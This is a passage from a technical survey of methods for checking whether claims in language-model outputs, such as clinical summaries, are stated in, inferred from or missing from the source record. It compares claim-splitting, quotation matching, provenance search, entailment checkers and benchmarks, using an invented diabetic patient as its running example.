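Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, works in three stages. A language model first selects the sentences with checkable content and removes any uncheckable wording from them. It then looks for ambiguity and, if the context doesn't settle the meaning, discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and puts brackets around information taken from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets effectively flag the splitter's own additions as inferences. Discarding ambiguous sentences is reasonable when measuring how factual a text is, but in a source check a person should review them.

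The researchers compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all the splitting. SAFE adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and rewrites the claims in a separate step, while DnD splits and rewrites in one prompt. The table gives the share of extracted claims that follow from the answer and its context, and the share of checkable details in the answer that the claims cover.

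| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful to the answer, but they leave out 44% of the checkable details. Any inference among those details would go unchecked. DnD misses the least, but about one in nine of its claims goes beyond what the answer contains. For a source check, an omission is usually worse than an unnecessary claim, which only adds a needless comparison. Claimify has the best balance in this test, but its developers ran the test themselves, on one set of answers, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. They reviewed samples of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and mostly agreed with them.

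A newer method, TriQua (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), tries to keep claims small without losing context. It writes the core of each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as time, place or cause as *qualifiers*. "His daughter drove him because he can no longer drive" would become (daughter, drove, patient), with the reason as a qualifier. The checker can then accept the core even if it rejects the reason.

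Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 200 long GPT-4 answers about varied subjects, with two large open models as judges. Depending on the judge, 1.5% to 2.0% of TriQua's claims did not follow from the answer, compared with 3.0% to 4.3% of VeriScore's. VeriScore's claims were more often understandable on their own, but sometimes because it had added context that wasn't in the answer. One of the judges was also the model that split the answers into claims, and the study did not check the judges' decisions against human labels.

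Checks of the splitting step have mostly found small errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims and found one factual error and 13 claims that needed more context. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers about veterinary medicine, had splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages. Five were slight changes of meaning, three incomplete splits and two unresolved pronouns. Correcting the problems barely changed the average score.

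These results are good for scoring whole texts but less reassuring for finding inferences. An error that hardly affects an average can still hide the one claim that matters, and claims in adjectives or "because" clauses are not counted separately from ordinary ones in these results. Asking a model to correct its own splits may not help. *CREDENCE* (2026) shows that such repairs can create new compound claims while removing old ones. Its rule-based repairs never increase the number of compound claims, provided the program reads the grammar correctly.

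Splitting claims doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues gave a checker short claims along with the evidence, it did slightly better with the original claims than with TriQua's pieces, with an F1 of 86.2% against 85.9% for one model and 87.6% against 83.5% for another. Wrongly rejecting one piece was enough to get the whole claim rejected. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps if each piece comes with its own evidence and reliable labels, but can make no difference or do harm if the pieces share one broad block of evidence. Checking a source for inferences still requires splitting, since a single verdict on "He is a diabetic who lives with his daughter" can't show which half the model inferred.

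### Matching quotations and numbers

The easiest way to find evidence is to search the record for the exact words or numbers in the claim. A program can do this without a language model, and two people who run it will get the same result.

*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of search on a database of molecules. A model had extracted numbers, compound names and snippets of supporting text from 100 chemistry articles. The researchers then searched the full text of each article for these items.

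| Type of field | Number checked | Found in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 235 | 231 (98.3%) |
| Compound names | 393 | 320 (81.4%) |
| Text snippets | 653 | 325 (49.8%) |

The 98.3% for numbers includes 15 that appear in the article but that the model put in the wrong field. Only 216 of the 235 numbers, or 92%, passed the direct test. Even those could belong to the wrong molecule, because an article can describe dozens of molecules and the test checked only for the number. Guan and colleagues report finding no unsupported numbers, although four of the 235 neither passed the direct test nor were among the 15 in the wrong field.

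Searching the invented patient's notes for the number in a claim can match a false claim or miss a true one. The claim "Takes 500 mg of metformin a day" is wrong, but a search for "500 mg" succeeds. A search for "1,000" finds nothing in the notes, even though "Takes 1,000 mg of metformin a day" is correct.

Guan and colleagues counted how many of each snippet's *8-grams*, or runs of eight consecutive words, also appeared in the article. A snippet passed if more than 80% of its 8-grams appeared there. Of the 653 snippets, 325 passed, and 115 shared no 8-gram with the article.

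This is a strict test. A 20-word snippet contains 13 runs of eight words. Changing one word in the middle breaks eight of them and leaves 38% intact, so the snippet fails. Changing the seventh and fourteenth words breaks all 13. Some of the failures could be close copies with a word or two altered, and others could be paraphrases or inventions. Guan and colleagues did not establish the cause. They keep the snippets to help find the right article and don't present them as quotations.

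If a model was told to copy passages exactly, a quotation that can't be found in the source record is a strong sign that the model changed or invented it. Language models copy text easily, so a search that ignores differences in spacing and punctuation should nearly always find a real passage. The claim the quotation was meant to support may still be true, but nobody has shown where the record supports it.

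Finding the quotation proves much less. A model that inferred diabetes from the metformin can copy "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" as accurately as a model that found a recorded diagnosis can copy the diagnosis. Both quotations would be genuine, so finding one in the record hardly helps to show whether the diagnosis was inferred or recorded.

### Searching by similarity and asking the model

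Exact matching fails when the record and the output use different words. A *similarity search* instead converts the claim and each passage of the record into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. It then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's. A search for "diabetic" could find "type 2 diabetes, diagnosed 2015" or "raised blood sugar".

A passage can be similar to a claim without supporting it, though. If the patient's notes mentioned that his mother had diabetes, that sentence would probably rank above the one about metformin. The checker would then receive a passage about the wrong person, and the doctor wouldn't learn that the claim is based on a prescription.

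The model that wrote the output can also name its own evidence. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested both approaches on five sets of 500 questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical texts. They gave a model a question, its answer and a document with numbered sentences, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. Then they asked the question again with only those sentences and checked whether the new answer was equivalent to the original.

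The chosen sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Similarity search did worse when limited to a small share of the text. The most similar 1% of the text reproduced 9% to 23% of answers, depending on the set of questions, and the most similar 10% reproduced 49% to 78%.

All three models are well behind current ones, which may choose better passages. The test may also reject passages that a human reader would accept. If a model picks "we employed 29,239 people" from Amazon's annual report, a person who knows the source can use that sentence, but a model given only the sentence cannot tell which company it describes. A passage can therefore fail this test and still be good evidence for a doctor who has the patient's file open.

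Evidence that is too narrow can also make a sound claim look unsupported. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines logical arguments in which each step cites the premises it relies on. In 230 cases, the step did not follow from the cited premises, but 191 of those steps (83%) did follow from the full set of premises. One such step cited only one of the two premises it needed, which were that Heinrich Schmidt belonged to certain organisations and that he was a German politician. The claim "A 72-year-old man takes metformin" likewise needs two sentences from the notes. If a claim fails against its evidence span, the checker should try again with more of the record before rejecting it.

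### Passages that reproduce the answer

Lin and colleagues propose a more reliable way to find a passage. They call a part of the text a *verifiable provenance* if the same model, asked the same question about that part alone, gives an equivalent answer. The provenance is *minimal* if removing any one sentence would change the answer.

The BLIP program first divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer. In the simplest version, it gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives its original answer again. It then tries removing sentences from those blocks, one at a time or in growing batches. It leaves out sentences whose removal doesn't change the answer, and repeats this until it can't remove any more.

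The final passage always reproduces the answer, because BLIP tests it at every step. Across the five question sets, the passage averaged between 3% and 11% of the document, and finding it cost about as much as answering the original question. On questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows contained the answer, BLIP found exactly those rows in at least 96% of cases. The three language models did so in 58% to 83%.

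A source check needs more than a passage that leads the model to the same answer. Suppose a model reads the invented patient's notes and, when asked what condition he has, answers "type 2 diabetes". BLIP removes the sentence about the cane, then the mentions of the daughter and the patient's age, and the answer stays the same. Removing the sentence about metformin changes the answer, so BLIP keeps that sentence.

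"Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" is now a minimal verifiable provenance for the diagnosis. The model originally inferred the diagnosis from this same passage, and when asked again, it repeated the inference. BLIP has correctly found the text that the claim rests on, but its guarantee would be the same if the notes had stated the diagnosis outright.

Lin and colleagues recognise that a model can produce the same answer from a passage that doesn't support it. They reserve the term *true provenance* for a passage that would lead a person to the same answer. In one of their examples, the question is when a paper was published, and the model gets the right year from a passage in the paper's reference list that cites a different paper from that year. BLIP can search for several passages, but a person has to decide which ones support the answer.

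A case from their user study is closer to the problem of unflagged inference. One question about police records concerned officers who had used force. BLIP returned a passage that listed John Smith (a pseudonym) as the "reporting officer" in the incident details. Readers couldn't tell from the passage whether he had used force or only written the report. The model had apparently inferred which was true, and it did so again when given only that passage.

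Like context attribution methods, BLIP can discard the sentence that supports a claim when the model already knows the answer. Following the definition strictly then leaves an empty passage, which would at least show that the model didn't need the document.

BLIP is still useful for shortening what a checker has to read. Eight people in the user study rated how useful passages were for assessing an answer, and BLIP's averaged 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for similarity search. A doctor would probably find the sentence about metformin very helpful for spotting that the diagnosis was a guess.

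### Showing that the record does not contain something

A checker needs only one passage to show that a record states a claim, but has to rule out every passage to show that it doesn't. Reading all four sentences about the invented patient takes seconds, but real patients can have hundreds of notes, and the diagnosis could be in any of them.

A claim that something is absent from a record also leaves the checker with no passage to quote. If the model's answer is "the notes don't mention smoking", BLIP can remove every sentence without changing the answer, so it returns an empty passage whether or not the model searched properly. Lin and colleagues warn that minimal passages become less useful for questions that involve negation. For a question about which officers a document mentions at most three times, a passage with one mention of each would give the right names without showing that the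 document mentions none of them more than three times.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models miss in long records. It used the notes of 68 patients at Stanford, with a median of 400 notes per patient and a maximum of 9,319. A model wrote questions and answers from these notes and physicians checked them, which left 508 questions. For 63 of these questions, the oldest evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record.

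The researchers tested nine models. Each either read as many recent notes as it could hold, received passages from a keyword or similarity search, or ran its own searches and decided when to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 with the recent notes was the best combination. Its answers included 78% of the facts in the reference answers on average, compared with 28% for the worst combination. Similarity search generally did as well as reading the recent notes and cost much less. Letting models run their own searches did no better than similarity search.

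In a sample of 50 answers, 99.2% of the facts the models reported were in the record, so their main fault was leaving things out. A model may have found some of the missing facts and left them out as unimportant. Cahoon and colleagues also found that comparing an answer with a single reference makes models look worse than they are. Checking one specific claim is easier than answering a broad question, so 22% is only a rough guide to how often a checker's search would miss something.

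Even a modest miss rate makes a search much less reliable when it reports that claims are missing from the record. Suppose an output has 100 claims, 90 of which are in the record, and a search misses 22% of those 90. It will report about 30 claims as missing, but about 20 of them, or two thirds, will be in the record.

Shorter documents give better results. Black (2026), in *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature*, had a model read whole physics papers and fill in measurements for each material sample. An expert compared ten of the records with their papers and agreed with all 59 of the fields the model had left empty, out of 100 checked. Several values the model did find appeared only once in the paper, in a table row or a caption, where a search of the main text would have missed them. With only 59 empty fields checked, the true error rate for empty fields could still be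 as high as 5%, and one paper is far shorter than 400 notes.

In place of a quotation, a checker can report where it looked and what it looked for. For the diabetes claim, it would list the notes it read, any it couldn't open, and search terms such as "diabetes", "T2DM" (a common abbreviation) and "HbA1c" (a blood test used to diagnose it). A doctor who sees that the search covered only the past two years knows to look for an older diagnosis.

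## Deciding whether the evidence states, implies or lacks the claim

After finding the best passage for a claim, most checkers test whether the record *supports* the claim. This catches inventions, but a well-founded inference passes because the record supports it. To catch an unflagged inference, a checker has to test whether the record *states* the claim.

The two tests give different results for the five claims about the invented patient.

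| Claim | Does the record support it? | Does the record state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily | Yes | Yes |
| Takes 1,000 mg of metformin a day | Yes | No |
| Has type 2 diabetes | Depends on how strict the checker is | No |
| Lives with his daughter | No | No |
| Walks unaided | No | No |

A lenient support test accepts the diabetes claim and catches only two of the four unstated claims, for a recall of 50%. A strict test catches three. Even a perfect support test would accept the daily dose, because the notes entail it without stating it.

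The statement test catches all four, but it groups a simple multiplication with a made-up living arrangement. A doctor would want to tell these apart, so it makes sense to run both tests. A claim that passes both is stated. A claim that is supported but not stated is an inference and may need a flag, while a claim that is neither should usually be removed from the summary. "Walks unaided" also needs a warning that the notes contradict it.

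### How checkers reach a verdict

The simplest checkers count shared words. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. By this measure, "Walks without a cane" matches "Walks with a cane" in three of its four words, although the two contradict each other. "500 mg of metformin, two times a day" matches "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" in only two of its eight words, although the two mean the same thing.

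An *entailment classifier* is a model that takes a passage and a claim and scores, usually from 0 to 1, how likely the passage is to support the claim. Many are small models trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) also describes a newer type, the *decision model*, which answers any yes-or-no question with a probability. Several companies released such models in 2026.

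A developer must choose a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. Suppose a classifier scores the five claims about the patient at 0.99, 0.93, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.02, in the order of the table. The diabetes claim, at 0.70, passes the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails a threshold of 0.8. The best threshold depends on whether it is more harmful to accept an invented claim or to reject a supported one. The developer should choose it using labelled examples that are not in the final test.

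A threshold of 0.95 would also reject the daily dose, but the classifier still wouldn't distinguish between a record that states the claim and one that only implies it. The score reflects the classifier's confidence that the passage supports the claim. An obvious calculation can therefore score higher than a claim that the record states in an unfamiliar abbreviation, such as "metformin 500 mg bd".

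A language model can also act as the judge. It receives the passage, the claim and a *rubric*, a set of written instructions that defines the possible verdicts. The rubric can include separate categories for stated and inferred claims, as MirageBench's does, and a developer can change the test by editing the rubric instead of training a new model. But the verdicts may depend on how the instructions are worded. In Murin's study of discharge summaries, rewording the prompt often changed whether a model treated a point as documented.

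### Accuracy on current benchmarks

The main public test of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It has 29,320 test claims, more than half of them from one dataset, RAGTruth. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes the collection as covering many subjects and including real errors by recent language models.

The benchmark uses *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If 90 of 100 claims have support, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. The overall score is the unweighted average over the 11 datasets, so RAGTruth counts no more than the smallest dataset.

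The table compares several leading systems as of 15 November 2026 with Qwen3-32B, a general open model that *HalluGuard* tested in 2025.

| System | Average of 11 datasets | RAGTruth | ExpertQA | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 87.8% | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 90.5% | 60.4% | 67.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 87.3% | 59.0% | 67.3% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 87.0% | 59.9% | 67.2% |
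| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 85.9% | 60.2% | 69.1% |

The best specialised checkers score only about two points higher than a general model from the year before. On ExpertQA, every system in the table scores about 60%, not far above chance. Since such different systems all score this low, the labels or the documents may be part of the problem.

AggreFact-CNN is probably the closest of these datasets to a summary of patient notes, because it pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. Most of the leading systems do poorly on it, but GauntletScore, a product of Hobbs and Hinson's company Genstrata, is well ahead. It splits each claim into parts and asks up to three models from different companies questions about them, which may help with long summaries. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own product, but they fixed its settings before the test, ran each claim once and released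 the verdict on every claim.

Using several models barely improved the overall score. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.0%, against 79.6% for the strictest of its three models alone, a difference that could easily be chance. It wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than that model but also caught fewer unsupported ones, because it counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. It was most reliable on the 20% of claims that its two faster models both classified as supported with high confidence, where its verdict was right 98.7% of the time.

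A checker can average near 80% and still miss many errors. Each of the two faster models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 10 of a summary's 100 claims lacked support, a checker with these rates would catch about seven of them, miss about three, and wrongly reject about 10 of the other 90. More than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

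These results also don't distinguish stated claims from inferred ones, because LLM-AggreFact has only two labels. A checker could score 100% and still accept "takes 1,000 mg of metformin a day" without noting that the record never gives that figure. GauntletScore has finer verdicts, including "Confirmed", "Probably true" and "Leans true", but they describe how strong the evidence is, so an inference that is certain can be "Confirmed" just as a direct statement can.

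Google's FACTS benchmarks instead rate the models that write answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages a model's accuracy over four tests, and only one of them, Grounding, measures whether the model keeps to a given document. Another measures what the model knows from training. A model can therefore raise its overall score by learning more facts, without keeping any closer to its documents.

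To measure how well checkers tell stated claims from inferred ones, researchers need test sets that label the two separately. Ding and colleagues showed that this is possible by dividing supported sentences into explicit and implicit ones.

### VERGE: checking the quotation and its meaning

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks separately whether a quotation is real and whether it supports the claim. The system reads clinical notes on adults under 50 and reports whether each note documents any of six possible warning signs of bowel cancer, such as rectal bleeding, or a family history of the disease.

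A language model first answers "yes" or "no" for each finding and quotes its evidence. A second step puts the answers into a standard form. This step has no access to the note, so it can't add evidence.

The checker then tests each "yes" in two stages. First, the *grounding test* looks for the quotation in the note, trying an exact match and then several measures of shared words and similar meaning, and rates the match as strong, moderate, weak or none. Then, in the *clinical-validity test*, a language model reads the whole note and judges whether the quoted passage is about this patient, whether the finding is current, and whether the passage directly supports it. The checker labels a claim "verified" if the match is strong or moderate and the claim passes the clinical-validity test, and "refine" otherwise.

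A "no" answer usually has no quotation to test, so the checker searches the note for evidence that the first model missed. It ignores denials such as "denies rectal bleeding", problems that have ended, and passages that mention a finding without confirming it. If it finds a passage that confirms the finding, the claim also goes to "refine".

Another step re-examines the "refine" claims and proposes corrections, which go back to the checker. If a corrected "yes" has no quotation from the note, the system changes it to "no". If a claim is still unresolved after five rounds, it goes to a person.

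A clinician labelled 4,033 note-finding pairs, and the note documented the finding in 702 of them. The table gives each system's precision and recall in reporting documented findings.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 76.4% | 70.5% |
| Rule-based program | 84.6% | 61.3% |
| Full VERGE system | 84.9% | 70.2% |

These rates imply that checking reduced the number of false findings from about 153 to about 88. In all, it corrected 98 wrong answers and made 35 right ones wrong. Only 61 claims, or 1.5%, needed a person. The rule-based program was almost as precise but missed more of the documented findings.

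The search for missed evidence was less successful. It sent 189 "no" answers back for correction, but recall stayed at about 70%, so the system must have lost about as many true findings as it recovered. About 209 of the 702 documented findings were still missing at the end.

Hooman and colleagues also tried using the first model's uncertainty to find wrong "no" answers. Of 571 uncertain "no" answers, only 53 were wrong. Reviewing the uncertain answers recovered five true findings and added 35 false ones.

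Checking the meaning mattered more than checking the quotation. Of the 367 claims that went to "refine", 222 failed the clinical-validity test, 46 had a weak match, 13 had no evidence, and only eight had a quotation that wasn't in the note. A program that only looked for quotations would have approved one claim in which the first model reported abdominal pain but accurately quoted a sentence about bright red blood from the rectum.

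The line about metformin would also pass the grounding test as evidence for the diabetes claim. It should then fail the clinical-validity test, because it doesn't directly document diabetes. Without a better quotation, the answer would become "no".

This keeps the guess out of the diagnosis field, which is right for VERGE because its labels record what a note documents. But a doctor reading a summary may well want to know that the patient probably has diabetes. A third verdict, "inferred", would keep that information and show where it came from.

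The results come from one health system, and a single clinician labelled the findings. The notes were short, with a median of 383 tokens. Every stage that needed a language model used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and fairly old. A stronger model might find more of the missing evidence.

VERGE also checks each claim against a single note, but the evidence may be elsewhere in the patient's file. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the patient's electronic health record to check text written by language models.

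### Deciding which inferences to allow

If a patient's record contains a low haemoglobin level but never mentions anaemia, a checker could reasonably accept or reject the claim that the patient is anaemic. Someone has to decide in advance whether to accept such inferences, and researchers have made quite different choices.

In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) had models summarise how ill emergency patients were, to help predict which patients would come back and need admission. A program then checked the summaries for conditions, medications, measurements and procedures that didn't match the patient's data. It used a permissive rule that accepted common clinical inferences, such as anaemia from low haemoglobin, hypertension from raised blood pressure and pyuria (white blood cells in the urine) from a urine test.

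Inferring anaemia from low haemoglobin is safer than inferring hypertension from a high blood pressure reading. Doctors define anaemia by low haemoglobin, so a low result comes close to entailing it. Hypertension is a lasting condition, and a high reading in an emergency department can also come from pain or fear. The rule therefore allows a model to diagnose hypertension from a single reading.

Even with these allowances, the program found at least one unsupported fact in about 24% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% of those by the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Most of the unsupported facts were medical conditions. A stricter rule could only have raised these rates. The program also missed anything outside its list of medical concepts, and the researchers used it at only one of their two hospitals.

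Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*. A language model generated explanations of why particular mental-health patients were at risk of returning to an emergency department, and two evaluators checked them for fabricated claims and for inferences with no basis in the documentation. If an explanation mentioned that a patient was homeless, the evaluators had to find this in the patient's records, even if the patient's demographic data made it likely.

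Both evaluators found 99 of 100 explanations accurate and agreed on every one, giving a Cohen's kappa of 1. This kappa is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on the one faulty explanation that both of them noticed. If one had missed it, they would still have agreed on 99 of 100 explanations, but kappa would have fallen to 0. The task also left little room for inference, since the model received a list of the patient's characteristics and mainly had to put them into words.

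*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares clinical notes with the tables of measurements, prescriptions and diagnoses from the same patients' records. Notes often contain an interpretation where the tables contain only numbers. The annotators counted the two as consistent if the numbers met the clinical criteria for the interpretation, looking up those criteria in medical references when necessary. This is a more careful form of the permissive rule, because each inference has to meet a known standard.

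They also found that the parts of a record often disagree. Of 8,042 items in the notes, 27% lacked support in the tables, as did 42% of those in discharge summaries. A checker that reads only the notes and one that reads only the tables could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same claim. Whoever sets the policy also has to decide which parts of the file count as the source record.

### Counting only the exact words

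*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether the evidence supported a diagnosis and whether it stated that diagnosis. The benchmark covers 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. A language model compared each diagnosis from the visit with the information available at admission, such as test results, scans, medications and medical history.

The rubric had three categories. A diagnosis was *supported* if a specific finding directly backed it up (32.7% of diagnoses), *partially supported* if the evidence was only indirect (37.0%), and *unsupported* if nobody could have derived it from the information available at admission (30.4%). A matching home medication counts as partial support, so diabetes inferred from metformin would be partially supported.

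Li and colleagues then classified each supported diagnosis as *explicit* if its full name, or every important word in it, appeared verbatim in the patient's information, and as *implicit* otherwise. Of these diagnoses, 43% were explicit and 57% were implicit.

The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't quite separate stated diagnoses from inferred ones. If the record has "CAD" and the diagnosis is "coronary artery disease", the rule counts the diagnosis as implicit, although any doctor would call it stated. Li and colleagues therefore treat 43% as a minimum. The rule can also count a diagnosis as explicit when the record contains all its words but doesn't state it, for example if the notes mention "type 2 diabetes" only as a condition the patient's mother had.

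Paraphrases probably make up a minority of the implicit group. Models without special training named 37% to 65% of the explicit diagnoses but 3% to 31% of the implicit ones. If most of the implicit diagnoses were abbreviations or synonyms, the models should have recognised them more often. A clinician who worked from the same information named 45% of the explicit and 48% of the implicit diagnoses.

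Based on these figures, a summary limited to diagnoses that appear word for word in the record would leave out more than half of those with direct support. Flagging these diagnoses would be better than removing them.

The next table applies the different policies to a patient whose record contains a low haemoglobin level but not the word "anaemia".

| Study | Verdict on "the patient has anaemia" |
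|---|---|
| Liu, Brown and colleagues | Accepted as a common clinical inference |
| Kwon and colleagues | Consistent if the level meets the clinical criterion |
| Li and colleagues | Supported, but implicit |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Unclear, since the record has the measurement but not the diagnosis |

Of these policies, only the one in *EarlyDx* would let a reader see both that the claim is sound and that the record doesn't contain it. A published rate of unsupported claims therefore means little unless the study also explains which inferences it allowed.

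### How often experts disagree

Even with a written policy, people disagree about borderline cases. Li and colleagues had four clinicians review the language model's verdicts on a random sample of 1,000 visits. Individual clinicians agreed with the model 67% to 76% of the time, and at least three of the four confirmed its verdict in 76% of cases. Each clinician's average kappa with the other three was between 0.51 and 0.64. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity about where direct support ends and partial support begins.

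If clinicians disagree this much, a checker's score depends partly on whose labels it has to match. *EarlyDx* shows this effect in diagnostic models. When Li and colleagues kept only the supported diagnoses that at least three clinicians had confirmed, the best model's F1 score rose from 0.563 to 0.697, but the order of the five models stayed the same.

Kwon and colleagues' annotators reached a higher agreement of 0.888 on whether notes and tables were consistent. They had a detailed protocol, which the researchers had refined in a pilot study, and they could consult doctors about difficult cases. The protocol probably helped, but comparing a note with a table of numbers also requires less judgement than deciding whether a scan directly supports a diagnosis.

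Writing common cases into the rubric could reduce disagreement between reviewers. For example, the rubric could specify that a medication alone never establishes a diagnosis, and that a laboratory value does so only if it meets a published definition. Reviewers would still disagree about unusual cases, but they would judge common evidence, such as metformin use or a haemoglobin value, consistently.

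### Mistakes in the checker's reasoning

A language model used as a checker can make the kind of inference it is supposed to catch. For example, most people on metformin have diabetes, so the checker may accept a metformin prescription as proof of that diagnosis.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, catalogued mistakes of this sort. Six models checked claims from medical answers against passages from the medical literature and explained their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 then looked for errors at six steps of each explanation:

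- choosing the relevant passages
- understanding them
- drawing conclusions from them
- judging how strong the evidence is
- giving a verdict that fits the reasoning
- using only information from the passages

GPT-5.4 got all six steps right in 89% of its explanations, the highest share, and Mistral Small 3 did so in 64%, the lowest. Mistral Small 3 often ignored passages that supported or contradicted the claim (20.6%) or misunderstood them (16%).

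The error most relevant to unflagged inferences is *inferential overreach*, in which the checker concludes more than the evidence justifies. It occurred in 6.4% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 12.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's, and was among the most common errors for both models. Overconfidence about weak evidence affected only 2.8% of GPT-5.4's explanations, but about 10% to 15% of the other models'.

Claude's labels may themselves contain errors. The researchers annotated 60 of the explanations by hand, and their agreement with Claude was 0.8.

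Good reasoning did not guarantee that a model found the errors. In a set of answers that clinicians had marked for factual mistakes, GPT-5.4 caught 25.6% of the mistakes, while Mistral Small 3 caught 34.9%, the highest share of the six models. Huang and colleagues conclude that many of Mistral's correct verdicts were lucky guesses. GPT-5.4 used about eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, but still caught 25.6%.

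These low rates shouldn't apply directly to source checks. The checkers had to find evidence among 30.3 million passages, and some claims may have had no suitable passage. Checking a summary against one patient's notes requires a much smaller search. Errors such as inferential overreach are more likely to occur in source checks too, because they arise after the checker has its evidence.

The results also depended on what counted as an error. The checkers could label a claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous. GPT-5.4 caught 25.6% of mistakes when only refuted claims counted as errors. Adding the claims that lacked evidence raised this to 41.9%, and adding the ambiguous ones raised it to 55.8%. Precision fell from 56.4% to 47.1%.

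When a checker searches the medical literature and finds no evidence for a claim, the claim may still be true, because the collection may lack the relevant article. In a source check, missing evidence is the most important result. A checker that rejects only contradicted claims would catch "walks unaided", which the record contradicts, but miss "lives with his daughter", which the record doesn't mention.

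## What the flag and the check catch together, and what both miss

A source check can supplement the model's own flags by catching some of the inferences the model didn't flag. It adds less if the check and the flags tend to miss the same claims.

### Four combinations

Each claim in an output either has an inference flag or doesn't, and the checker either finds the claim stated in the record or doesn't. The examples below could come from a summary of the invented patient's notes.

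| Flag | Checker's verdict | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" | Accept the claim |
| None | Not stated | "Has type 2 diabetes" | Add a flag |
| Inferred | Stated | "Walks with a cane (inferred)" | Review the flag |
| Inferred | Not stated | "Lives with his daughter (inferred)" | Remove the claim or send it to a person |

A claim the record doesn't state can stay in the summary if the record gives it some support, so the diabetes claim needs only a flag. A flag isn't enough for the claim about the daughter, because it has no real support.

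When the checker finds a flagged claim in the source record, either the flag or the check may be wrong. The model may have flagged a recorded fact, as with the cane. But the checker may have matched the diabetes claim to a sentence about the patient's mother, and removing the flag automatically would then present a correctly flagged guess as a recorded diagnosis.

Existing systems handle unstated claims differently. *ODKE+* (2025), which extracts facts for a knowledge base, keeps only facts that a checking model labels as explicitly supported, so it would probably drop the diabetes claim. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets, prompts the extracting model to write "Not stated" in any field the source paper doesn't support, and to give a page number and a short quotation for every other field. A separate audit then re-examines whether a dataset belongs in the catalogue and which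 countries it represents.

*PAGR* (2026), a proposed framework for retrieving facts from text, requires an independent check before a fact enters the database, because an extraction is evidence only of how the model interpreted a passage, which may differ from what the passage says. The check can take several forms, including a comparison with the passage, a second extractor or a human reviewer. It is harder to establish that any of these is independent of the model that made the claim.

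### The arithmetic of combining them

As an invented example, suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 claims, of which 700 are stated in the source records and 300 are inferences. The model flags 180 of the inferences and none of the stated claims, so its flags have a recall of 60% and a precision of 100%. That leaves 820 unflagged claims, 120 of which are inferences.

A checker then examines the 820 claims that the model didn't flag. It catches 80% of the 120 inferences among them and wrongly objects to 5% of the 700 stated claims. The first column of results shows this case. In the second column, the checker catches only half of the unflagged inferences. The third column uses the original rates, but only 50 of the 1,000 claims are unstated.

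| | First case | Checker catches half | Only 50 unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated claims | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged by the model | 180 | 180 | 30 |
| Caught by the checker | 96 | 60 | 16 |
| Missed by both | 24 | 60 | 4 |
| False alarms | 35 | 35 | about 48 |
| Precision of the checker's warnings | 73% | 63% | 25% |

In the first case, the flags and the check together find 276 of the 300 unstated claims, or 92%. In the third, they find the same share, but three out of four warnings are false. The checker is just as accurate in the third case, but it has 950 stated claims to be wrong about and only 20 unflagged inferences to find. When a model rarely adds anything to the record, even a good checker will therefore produce a frustrating list of warnings.

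### Why the checker's overall recall isn't enough

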